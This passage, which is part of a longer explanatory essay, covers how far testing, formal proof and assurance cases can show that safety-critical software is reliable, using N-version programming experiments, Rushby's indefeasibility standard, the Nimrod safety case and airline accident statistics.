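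A gradual rise in ordinary crashes would be harder to notice than that crash. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and only Waymo published its mileage in the years the institute studied. Outsiders therefore could not work out whether other companies' cars crashed more often than people do.

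## How much can testing and mathematical proof establish?

Waymo considers 271 million miles too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is much harder to check. Two 1993 papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could confirm that a program meets such a limit.

### Three billion hours without a failure

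The rule of three from drug trials also works for hours of running. If a program fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence after t hours without a failure:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ t ≈ 3 ÷ t

To show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers need 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running at the same time.

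In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a computer that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing one such computer would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and engineers testing 10,000 at once would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that the equipment is so expensive that a test rarely uses more than ten copies.

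Running the tests faster than real time helps with some systems, because the amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs the program has to handle. A flight-control program may handle ten inputs a second, or 36 trillion in a billion hours, while a system that handles one a day would receive only about 42 million in that time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's wait of 1.14 million years falls to about 16 months for the once-a-day system but stays the same for flight control. For the same reason, about 50,000 tests could support the figure that British inspectors allow for a reactor's shutdown computers, which rarely have to act.

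Engineers can also measure how quickly a program improves as they remove its faults, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs, assuming that each repair would keep reducing the failure rate by the same proportion. For one program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. It would take that long because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

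### Why a clean record predicts so little

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem from the other direction. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t? They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a set of beliefs held before the test, and revises it in the light of the results. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the answer is

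P(t more hours without failure) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of completing another 1,000 and only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing another million. This result agrees with the 95 percent confidence bound, though it sounds much weaker. A program with a failure rate exactly at the bound of 3/t would have only a 5 percent chance of lasting another t hours.

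Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a program was made. But they also calculate how confident an engineer would have to be before testing. Suppose she wants to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, she must already have thought the chance was 46 percent, so the test raised it by just four percentage points.

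In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to treating software failures as random. A program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. A program that mishandles leap days could start on March 1, 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail on February 29, 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each is also not the same as running one copy for a million hours, because it gives no evidence about what happens after the first hour.

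*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the usual reply that a program always fails in the same circumstances, but nobody knows beforehand what those are or when they will arise. Probability describes that ignorance. This seems to justify using probabilities, but it does not help with the leap day, because the conditions engineers tested were unlike those on that day. The 3/t bound is therefore a best case, which holds only if the test conditions match those in service, the program does not change, and the testers notice every failure.

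In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computers had since made very long simulated tests possible. How much confidence such a test can give depends more on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers is correct.

### Several programs instead of one

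Aircraft designers get very low failure rates from ordinary valves by using two that fail independently. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Engineers could then test each version to a modest level and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

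In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

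Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Using students from different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared at both.

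Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on an independently chosen tenth of the hard inputs and never on easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. A failure by the first program is a sign that the input is hard, so the second is more likely to fail too.

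Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, have made it easy to repeat the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models and asked each for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 versions were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages often did not prevent shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

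Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the technique is worth using. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result came from a single, fairly small program.

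Butler and Finelli explain why an engineer cannot show by experiment that her own three versions fail independently at the low rates safety-critical systems require. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, the system fails hundreds of times more often than she thinks, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

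### Confidence that there are no faults

All these calculations assume that the program will fail eventually. Rushby escapes the problem by allowing for the possibility that it never will. He uses the model introduced earlier, which comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*:

p(n) = c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ

Here p(n) is the chance of surviving n flights, c is our confidence that the program has no faults, and f is its chance of failing on each flight if it has any. Suppose c is 0.9, f is one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and all the aircraft of one type make 100 million flights between them. Then (1 − f)ⁿ is about 0.368, and

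p(n) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368 ≈ 0.937

Without any confidence that the program is free of faults, the chance of no failure would be only 36.8 percent, and over a billion flights it would fall to about one in 22,000. With 90 percent confidence (c = 0.9), it would never fall below 90 percent. Testing could not establish that minimum, because it can only show that faults are rare.

Nobody knows f, but early success can justify later flights whatever f is, as with an airliner's test flights. If c was 0.9 at the start, then after ten million flights without a failure, the next 90 million have at least about a 93 percent chance of being free of failures. That chance is lowest when f is about one in 38 million, because a fault that rare could easily cause no failure in the first ten million flights and still cause one in the next 90 million. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a failure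 already, while a rarer one would probably not cause one in the later flights either.

This argument depends heavily on c, and it is not obvious how to justify a figure like 0.9. The record of earlier programs might help. Littlewood and Strigini use a rule for someone who starts with no knowledge of how likely success is. After seeing n successes in n attempts, that person should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to success on the next attempt. Eight fault-free programs out of eight would therefore justify a confidence of 0.9 that the ninth is fault-free. But nobody can directly observe that a program has no faults, and engineers have no agreed measure of how similar a new program is to the old ones.

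The two experiments suggest that a 0.9 chance of being free of faults is hard to achieve. All of the programs had passed their acceptance tests, but only six of the 27 written by students and 27 of the 48 written by agents handled a million inputs without failing. Airliner software is checked far more thoroughly than these programs were, so its chance of being free of faults should be higher, but the experiments cannot show how much higher.

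Another source of evidence is how the program was made. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice consists largely of avoiding and removing faults, so it is evidence that a program has no faults rather than direct evidence of a particular failure rate. This fits the standard for airborne software, which requires careful work but doesn't assign a failure rate. They also complain that there is little hard evidence of how well these practices work. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to test the theory that following a standard justifies confidence that a program has no faults, and that this confidence supports predictions of failure-free operation. Without such evidence, the figure of 0.9 is an expert's judgement.

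This kind of confidence also makes redundancy easier to analyse. Suppose a complex system fails on one demand in 1,000, and its backup is so simple that engineers put the chance that it contains any fault at one in 1,000. A backup with no faults works on every input, however hard, so the chance that both systems fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This calculation doesn't assume that two faulty programs fail independently. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on this method, adds an allowance for causes that could defeat both systems at once, such as a misunderstood requirement. The chapter sets this allowance at one in 100,000, following a limit used in the British nuclear industry, which brings the total to about 1.1 in 100,000. About nine-tenths of the estimated risk comes from these shared causes, so improving either program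 would hardly reduce it.

### Working from a single judgement

A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Experts find this very hard to supply. In a method called conservative Bayesian inference, Bishop and colleagues instead ask for one judgement, such as "I am 99 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000," and then find the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

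Before any testing, the most pessimistic reading is very bad. It puts the 99 percent at exactly one failure in 2,000 demands, and the remaining 1 percent on a system that always fails:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

The expert can therefore claim only that the system will fail on about one demand in 95, and most of that figure comes from her 1 percent of doubt. Even a short test is valuable here because it rules out the very high failure rates that her judgement left open. A system that always fails, for example, would fail its first test. After only 50 successful demands, the worst-case probability of failure per demand drops to 0.000573, or about one in 1,750.

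The claim can never become better than one in 2,000, however many further tests succeed, because the expert has not said how likely any better figure is. This limit disappears if she also assigns some probability to the program having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts may find such a judgement easier to defend than a claim about tiny failure rates. An expert can cite a simple design and a partial proof of correctness as reasons to think the program has no faults. It is harder to say what evidence would show that a program is faulty but fails only once in a billion hours.

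The prior that gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand may not give the worst case over the next million. An engineer therefore cannot use the worst-case figure for one demand to calculate the chance that a system survives its whole service life. She has to find the worst-case prior for that longer period separately.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input at once. For example, before a program is ever run, a proof could reveal that a counter will overflow on the 65,536th run. Proof could therefore give much better reason than testing to believe that a program has no faults.

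A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, given certain assumptions about the machine. One such assumption failed in binary search, a standard way of finding an entry in a sorted list. The program repeatedly finds a midpoint by adding two positions in the list and halving the result. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the version he had written for the Java language had contained an unnoticed fault for about nine years. A well-known textbook had proved a version with the same fault correct. The proof was valid for ordinary whole numbers, but in typical computer arithmetic a sum above about 2.1 billion becomes negative, so with a very long list the program looked for an entry at a position that did not exist.

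Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this kind of mismatch from mistakes in the proof. Better tools can make mistakes in proofs rare, but a proof still applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. Bridge builders have the same problem, so they make the bridge stronger than their calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, since a program cannot be made 50 percent stronger in case its specification is wrong.

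A proof can depend on several things outside the program:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The specification describes safe behaviour | The developers overlooked a situation, such as a wet runway |
| The proof tools are sound | A fault in the checker lets it accept an invalid proof |
| The compiler translates the program correctly | The machine runs instructions that differ from the ones proved |
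| The hardware behaves as described | A chip has a design flaw, or radiation changes a stored number |
| The environment stays within stated limits | A sensor sends a value that the specification ruled out |

Engineers can reduce some of these doubts separately. They can check a proof with a second tool, verify the compiler, or measure how often a chip fails. The specification is harder to check, because they have to compare it with what people need and how the world behaves, neither of which is a mathematical object. The software of the Airbus that ran off the runway in Warsaw met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the accident.

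### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished a program as an abstract object, about which people can prove theorems, from a program running on a physical machine. The machine's behavior depends on physical causes, so no one can deduce it without premises about the physical world. Those premises rest on observation and could be false. Fetzer concluded that proof can never guarantee how a running program will perform.

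The article provoked angry letters from computer scientists, who said it misrepresented their field's aims. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise suggested that the dispute was about applied mathematics in general, where a proof always concerns a model of something rather than the thing itself. An engineer who calculates the stress in a beam also relies on a model, and the calculation is still worth doing.

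Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make a physical system certain to work, so it is wrong to advertise verified software as infallible. But a proof is still important evidence for a regulator who wants well-supported belief rather than certainty, because it replaces doubts about trillions of possible inputs with doubts about a short list of assumptions.

Experience could show how often those assumptions fail, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues later looked for such cases in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs in three verified systems and traced them to mistaken assumptions, including ones about the specification, the proof tools and the unverified code around the verified part. The proofs were apparently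 sound, but the systems could still crash or return wrong answers.

### Cheaper proofs

For a long time, the main practical objection to formal verification was the labor it required. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in 2009 spent about 20 person-years on proofs for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying the millions of lines of code in an airliner would take thousands of person-years.

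Better tools had begun to reduce the work that formal methods require before language models could help. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial in which engineers checked car software containing 48 deliberate errors. Human reviewers and two kinds of automated tool each found all 48, but the tool based on formal methods was 60 to 80 percent faster, and in one case cut the time from 52 hours to 10. Tudor works for the company that makes the tool, so the result needs independent confirmation.

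Language models can now write many proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave general-purpose models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools complete much of the proof automatically, but on only 27 percent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. Models have improved considerably since then, so these rates probably understate what they can do in late 2026. However, most of the benchmark's programs were short, and its success rates cannot be used to estimate the cost of verifying a flight-control system.

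Writing proofs is an especially suitable task for an unreliable AI model, because a sound checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can easily try again. Engineers therefore do not have to trust the model's reasoning, though they would if it had reviewed the code and declared it safe. They still have to trust the checker, the compiler and the hardware, just as they would if a person had written the proof.

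Engineers also have to read the specification more carefully than before. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove that it does. She also has to require that the output contain exactly the same entries as the input. She would notice this omission the first time she ran the program, but a similar omission in a program that decides when an aircraft is on the ground might go unnoticed until an aircraft landed on a wet runway.

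## When is a belief in safety well enough supported?

Proofs, tests and records of careful development each justify part of a belief that a system is safe, but someone still has to put them together and decide whether anything is missing. Developers of the most critical airborne software must meet 71 objectives under DO-178C, but Rushby complains that such guidelines require large amounts of evidence with no explicit rationale. An assurance case is meant to supply that rationale. British nuclear operators have to write safety cases, and an assurance case extends the idea to properties other than safety, such as security.

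### An assurance case for a lift

Suppose a manufacturer claims that the software in its lift never moves the lift while the doors are open. This top claim rests on two smaller claims:

- The version that engineers tested never moves the lift while the doors are open.
- The version they tested is the one installed in the lift.

The evidence for the claim about the tested version is the results of 10,000 simulated journeys, with a description of how engineers chose them. The evidence for the claim about the installed version is the records of which program went into which lift. At each step, the engineers also write down why the evidence or the smaller claims are enough to support the claim. This example simplifies one of Rushby's, and real cases are far larger.

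If both smaller claims are true, the top claim must be true, so that step is deductive. The step from 10,000 successful journeys to "never" is not, because the next journey might go wrong. Rushby therefore uses logic to check the steps between claims, and judgement or probability to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim as a premise. All the uncertainty should then be in the evidence, where reviewers can look for it.

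### Why Rushby does not ask for knowledge

Rushby thinks humans cannot attain knowledge, so he asks engineers for well-justified belief. His test is whether the belief is indefeasible, meaning that no new information would make us give it up or, "more realistically", that we cannot imagine any that would.

The case of Tom Grabit shows why an engineer's standard for belief can differ from a philosopher's. Philosophers have to decide whether his mother's false claim can prevent us from knowing that he stole the book, even if we never hear it. An engineer doesn't need to settle this, because she can investigate an objection only once someone has thought of it. Suppose a passenger reports that the lift moved with its doors open, but a camera recording shows that they were closed. The report is a defeater for the belief that the lift is safe, and the recording defeats the report. The engineer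 can keep both in the assurance case, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can see how it was answered.

Rushby's standard is much easier to apply than the one Lehrer and Paxson proposed for knowledge, because it requires only that "we cannot imagine any" defeaters, not that none exist. Whether a belief passes therefore depends on who is trying to imagine them, and a belief that passes can still be false. The test still demands more than ordinary justified belief, because people must have searched for objections and answered them.

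### Missing evidence and limited evidence

No set of tests covers every journey, so anyone can imagine a further test that the lift would fail. If that possibility counted as a defeater, no tested system could pass. Rushby avoids this by distinguishing "noetic" defeaters, which show that something is wrong or missing, from the "graduated" weakness of evidence that is sound but incomplete.

If the program that checks the test results mistakes open doors for closed ones, the 10,000 successes are no evidence of safety, and another million would not be either. The same is true if engineers tested one version and installed another. Rushby requires developers to eliminate such defeaters, but only to manage ordinary incompleteness, for example by running more tests or adding a different kind of evidence.

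Reviewers can look for defeaters by trying to contradict a claim, for example with a recording of the lift moving with its doors open. They can also accept the evidence but question whether the claim follows from it, or question the evidence itself.

The boundary between the two kinds of weakness is not always clear. If engineers simulated only journeys with mains power, they might just need to run more tests that include journeys after a power cut. But if the software starts up differently after a power cut, the argument has a gap because the existing tests don't cover that behaviour.

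### How much a piece of evidence weighs

Passing a test is good evidence only if a faulty program would probably have failed it. Rushby recommends a measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952:

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) ÷ (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

Here P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, near 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

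Suppose a correct lift program has a 95 percent chance of passing all the tests, because the checking program occasionally raises a false alarm, and a faulty one has a 5 percent chance. The weight of a pass is

(0.95 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9

If a faulty program had an 80 percent chance of passing the tests, the weight would be only 0.15 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.09.

Weight is different from confidence. If the engineer thought beforehand that the program was as likely to be correct as faulty, a pass with a weight of 0.9 would make her 95 percent confident that it was correct. If she had started at 10 percent, she would reach only 68 percent. If she was already 99 percent confident, a test that every program passes would leave her just as confident. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) therefore recommends that developers consider how much the evidence has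 changed their confidence as well as how high it is.

Other measures of weight can rank evidence differently. One piece of evidence might raise an engineer's confidence from 10 to 50 percent, and another from 50 to 95 percent. John Maynard Keynes's measure ranks the first piece higher, because it multiplies her confidence by 5 and the second multiplies it by only 1.9. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure ranks the second higher, scoring it 0.9 and the first 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong. Finding the probabilities is harder. Rushby concedes that credible ones are difficult to obtain and that skilled people will usually judge the evidence without calculating, but he thinks they can sharpen their judgement by trying out different numbers.

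The measures also help explain why engineers want different kinds of evidence. After 10,000 successful journeys, another success on a similar journey is expected, so it adds little evidence of safety. Static analysis, in which a tool examines the program without running it, can cover every possible journey, but only for certain kinds of fault. A program that passed the tests by luck is less likely to pass static analysis as well.

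Strong evidence can still support the wrong claim. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed armour more than the fuselage, despite having fewer holes, because aircraft hit in the engine had crashed and were missing from the count. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the story to explain why developers should state separately what they measured and what they infer from it.

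### Objections that nobody has imagined

The less imaginative a team is, the more easily it can say that it cannot think of any more defeaters. The analysts who overlooked a flood in the earlier reactor example could honestly have said that they could not think of any more.

Rushby answers that the search itself needs evidence. Reviewers can ask whether the engineers used a recognised method to look for hazards, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past. Suppose engineers had used the method on 50 earlier lifts, and years of service revealed that they had missed a serious hazard in two of them. Reviewers could then roughly estimate how likely the new lift's list of hazards is to be complete. This is a sensible way to judge a search, but it only supports a belief that the list is probably complete, and "indefeasible" suggests more than that.

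A method's past record is least helpful when the system or its surroundings are new. Bloomfield borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that people first try to fit unprecedented events into old categories. He thinks disasters happen when people dismiss something as impossible because it does not fit.

Another worry is that the standard invites endless objections. Rushby replies that a good case makes bad objections quicker to dismiss, because the developers have already recorded the answers. This seems right for repeated objections, but a new one still takes time to investigate, even if it turns out to be baseless.

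### Must every step be deductive?

Suppose the manufacturer argues that its lift is safe because it cannot fall, move with its doors open or trap people in a fire. The argument is not deductive, since all three claims could be true and the lift could still crush someone's hand in the doors. Many engineers would accept the argument as long as the three claims strongly supported its conclusion. Rushby objects that any gap between the claims and the conclusion could conceal a defeater.

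He fixes this by adding the claim that the list includes every hazard. If that is true and the manufacturer has dealt with every hazard on the list, the lift must be safe, so the step is deductive. The developers then have to give evidence that the list is complete.

Critics argue that real systems are too complex and uncertain for deductive arguments. A related objection from the philosophy of science is that nobody can list every exception to a rule such as "a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature". The rule fails, for example, if someone is hammering one end flat or has encased part of the bar in something rigid. Rushby accepts that engineers cannot be sure they have found every exception. He still prefers an argument with a definite list of assumptions, because reviewers can then see what the engineers are prepared to defend.

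Adding the claim doesn't change how unsure the engineer is about the lift, but it gives a reviewer a specific statement to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby have since softened the requirement, asking for arguments that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

### How small doubts add up

Imagine a safety case with 100 independent premises, each 99 percent likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is

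0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Even if each of the 100 premises in a safety argument is convincing enough to accept and every step is deductive, at least one premise is probably false. To be 90 percent confident that all 100 are true, an engineer would need to be about 99.9 percent confident of each. A similar problem is the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes each statement in her book but also believes that the book contains mistakes.

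If the premises are not independent, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from zero to 99 percent. It is 99 percent if they are always true or false together, and zero if each is false in a different 1 percent of cases.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby proposed calculating confidence in a whole case either by multiplying the confidence in its parts, as above, or by adding up the doubts. With either formula, leaving out evidence can raise the result. If the manufacturer deleted the installation records and the claim they support, the calculated confidence in the lift would rise. Bloomfield and Rushby expected people to notice that the argument no longer worked without the deleted claim, but by August 2025 they had stopped recommending either formula for general use.

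The replacement, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) set out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, depends on how the claims support the conclusion. If testing and static analysis address the same worry in different ways, their doubts multiply. An engineer who is 95 percent confident because of the tests and 90 percent confident because of the analysis has a combined doubt of

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

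so she is 99.5 percent confident. She also has to believe that the two methods are sufficiently independent. If she is only 90 percent sure of that, the method multiplies 99.5 by 0.9 and gives about 89.5 percent. This seems too low, because she was 95 percent confident from the tests alone. Even if the two methods miss the same faults, she still has the tests, so her overall confidence should be about 99 percent.

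When claims deal with separate hazards, the new method averages the confidence in each claim, weighted by how much each hazard matters. For 100 equally important hazards with 99 percent confidence in each claim, the result is 99 percent. That may be a fair estimate of how much of the danger the manufacturer has dealt with. But if the doubts are independent, the probability that the manufacturer has dealt with all 100 hazards is 37 percent.

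### Which doubts can remain

Some doubts will remain in any real case. An engineer might design a lift to survive the failure of one door sensor and have good evidence that this is enough, but still be unable to rule out two failures at once. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such residual doubts if the developers identify them and show that the risk from each is small. This risk depends on how likely the developers are to be wrong and how bad the result could be.

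Small doubts also have to be few enough. If a tool cannot decide whether some parts of a program are correct, people have to check those parts by hand, and they may make mistakes. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, ten such parts "might be OK, but not 100". They count a doubt as negligible only if many like it would still not matter, as with warnings about untidy programming style.

On this account, a case can be indefeasible while doubts remain, as long as they would not change the decision to use the system. How much doubt is acceptable therefore depends on the consequences of failure, as it did when the caretaker was deciding whether to test her drainage pump.

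### Numbers that hide bad arguments

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. They altered the original authors' examples and found that every method could give implausible results. In one example, a system was safe if engineers had eliminated two hazards and the list of hazards was complete. When confidence in the list's completeness was cut from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods "require further validation", and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) repeats this judgement.

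Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would never calculate anything from a list that was almost certainly incomplete, because reviewers would already have rejected the argument. This answers the extreme example, but it relies on reviewers to find problems that the calculation doesn't detect. They also say that the absolute values from their earlier formulas meant little and that people should use them only to compare arguments. Researchers are still developing new methods. For example, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence with separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

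Counting the answered objections is simpler. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method in which an engineer who has found ten objections, called defeaters, and resolved eight of them reports "eight out of ten". This score is not a probability. Developers could inflate it by inventing and answering trivial objections, and it doesn't show whether the two that remain are fatal to the safety argument.

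Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a number does not show how someone arrived at it. Two engineers might both write 90 percent, one after studying ten years of records and the other on a hunch. They propose marking each claim true, false or uncertain, and calling it true only when strong evidence from trustworthy people and methods supports it. In their example, software finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do, but experts might find more by inspecting a structure in person, so the claim that the software matches them remains uncertain. Hafver and colleagues would reject any argument with such uncertainty unless developers can turn it into an assumption that someone controls. Their method avoids false precision but treats trivial and serious doubts alike.

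### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and usually find some. She thought they should try to show how the system could be unsafe, and complained that there was little data on whether safety cases work.

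One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had accepted a safety case for the aircraft, prepared largely by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

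Rushby accepts that confirmation bias is the main objection to assurance cases. He recommends that several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced their approach, also requires developers to look for potential defeaters and record them. In another method, eliminative argumentation, engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. They have used this method for the system that prevents damage to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

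The Nimrod accident shows that reviewers are not enough by themselves. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, supported the safety case without properly checking it. The open hazards were already a list of unanswered questions, so recording defeaters would have helped only if somebody had insisted on resolving them.

One bad safety case also does not show that aircraft would be safer without safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter, easier to understand, and renamed "risk cases". The new name might have helped with the problem Leveson raised, because people writing a risk case are asked to describe the danger instead of arguing that it is absent.

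### Understanding that is "true enough"

Bloomfield worries about safety cases that nobody understands, so he proposes making understanding an explicit requirement. He draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that someone understands a subject when they can use what they have learned to explain, draw conclusions and act, and that collecting facts is not enough. Elgin also warns that adding claims can reduce confidence in the whole, which fits the arithmetic of the 100 premises. She prefers fewer claims and a theory of how they fit together.

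In Elgin's view, understanding often depends on simplifications that are false but "true enough" for a purpose. The lift's engineers might treat its doors as always either open or closed, although they take two seconds to move, so that every combination of door and motor states can be checked. This simplification is true enough for finding faults in the program's logic, but not for judging whether the doors could crush a hand.

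This appears to conflict with Rushby's demand for true premises. Bloomfield answers that developers can justify a simplification in the assurance case, for example by arguing that the doors' closing time does not matter for a particular claim. That premise can be true even though the simplified description of the doors is false.

A false account can also be coherent, as conspiracy theories are, so Bloomfield wants evidence that connects the account to the real system. He proposes an "Understanding Basis", a document explaining why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. Each person involved would also write a "Personal Understanding Statement" explaining what they understand, what they doubt and why they think they understand enough.

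People often believe they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it step by step. Bloomfield suggests testing reviewers by giving them a plausible but flawed argument, or by asking them to defend a case without the software that helped produce it. A manager who signed the lift's safety case might discover she cannot say what happens after a power cut.

It is not yet clear how much understanding would be enough, or how to assess it when no single person understands the whole system. Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary, and the trials that could show whether his proposals lead to better decisions have yet to be run.

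## How have certified systems performed in service?

The older methods of approving aircraft and reactors have decades of experience behind them, unlike Bloomfield's proposals. That experience is enough to check roughly whether aircraft stay within their failure limits. The makers of some new reactors claim less than one core-damage accident in a million years of operation, and the experience so far is hardly enough to check that claim.

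### How often airliners crash

Airlines had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). They had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

The totals vary with the definition. IATA includes propeller aircraft with turbine engines. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers only larger jets, and lists 36 accidents, three of them fatal, in 33.1 million departures in 2025. It leaves out the year's deadliest crash, Air India 171, because the cause had not yet been officially determined. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year for 2020 to 2024, about twice IATA's average for 2021 to 2025.

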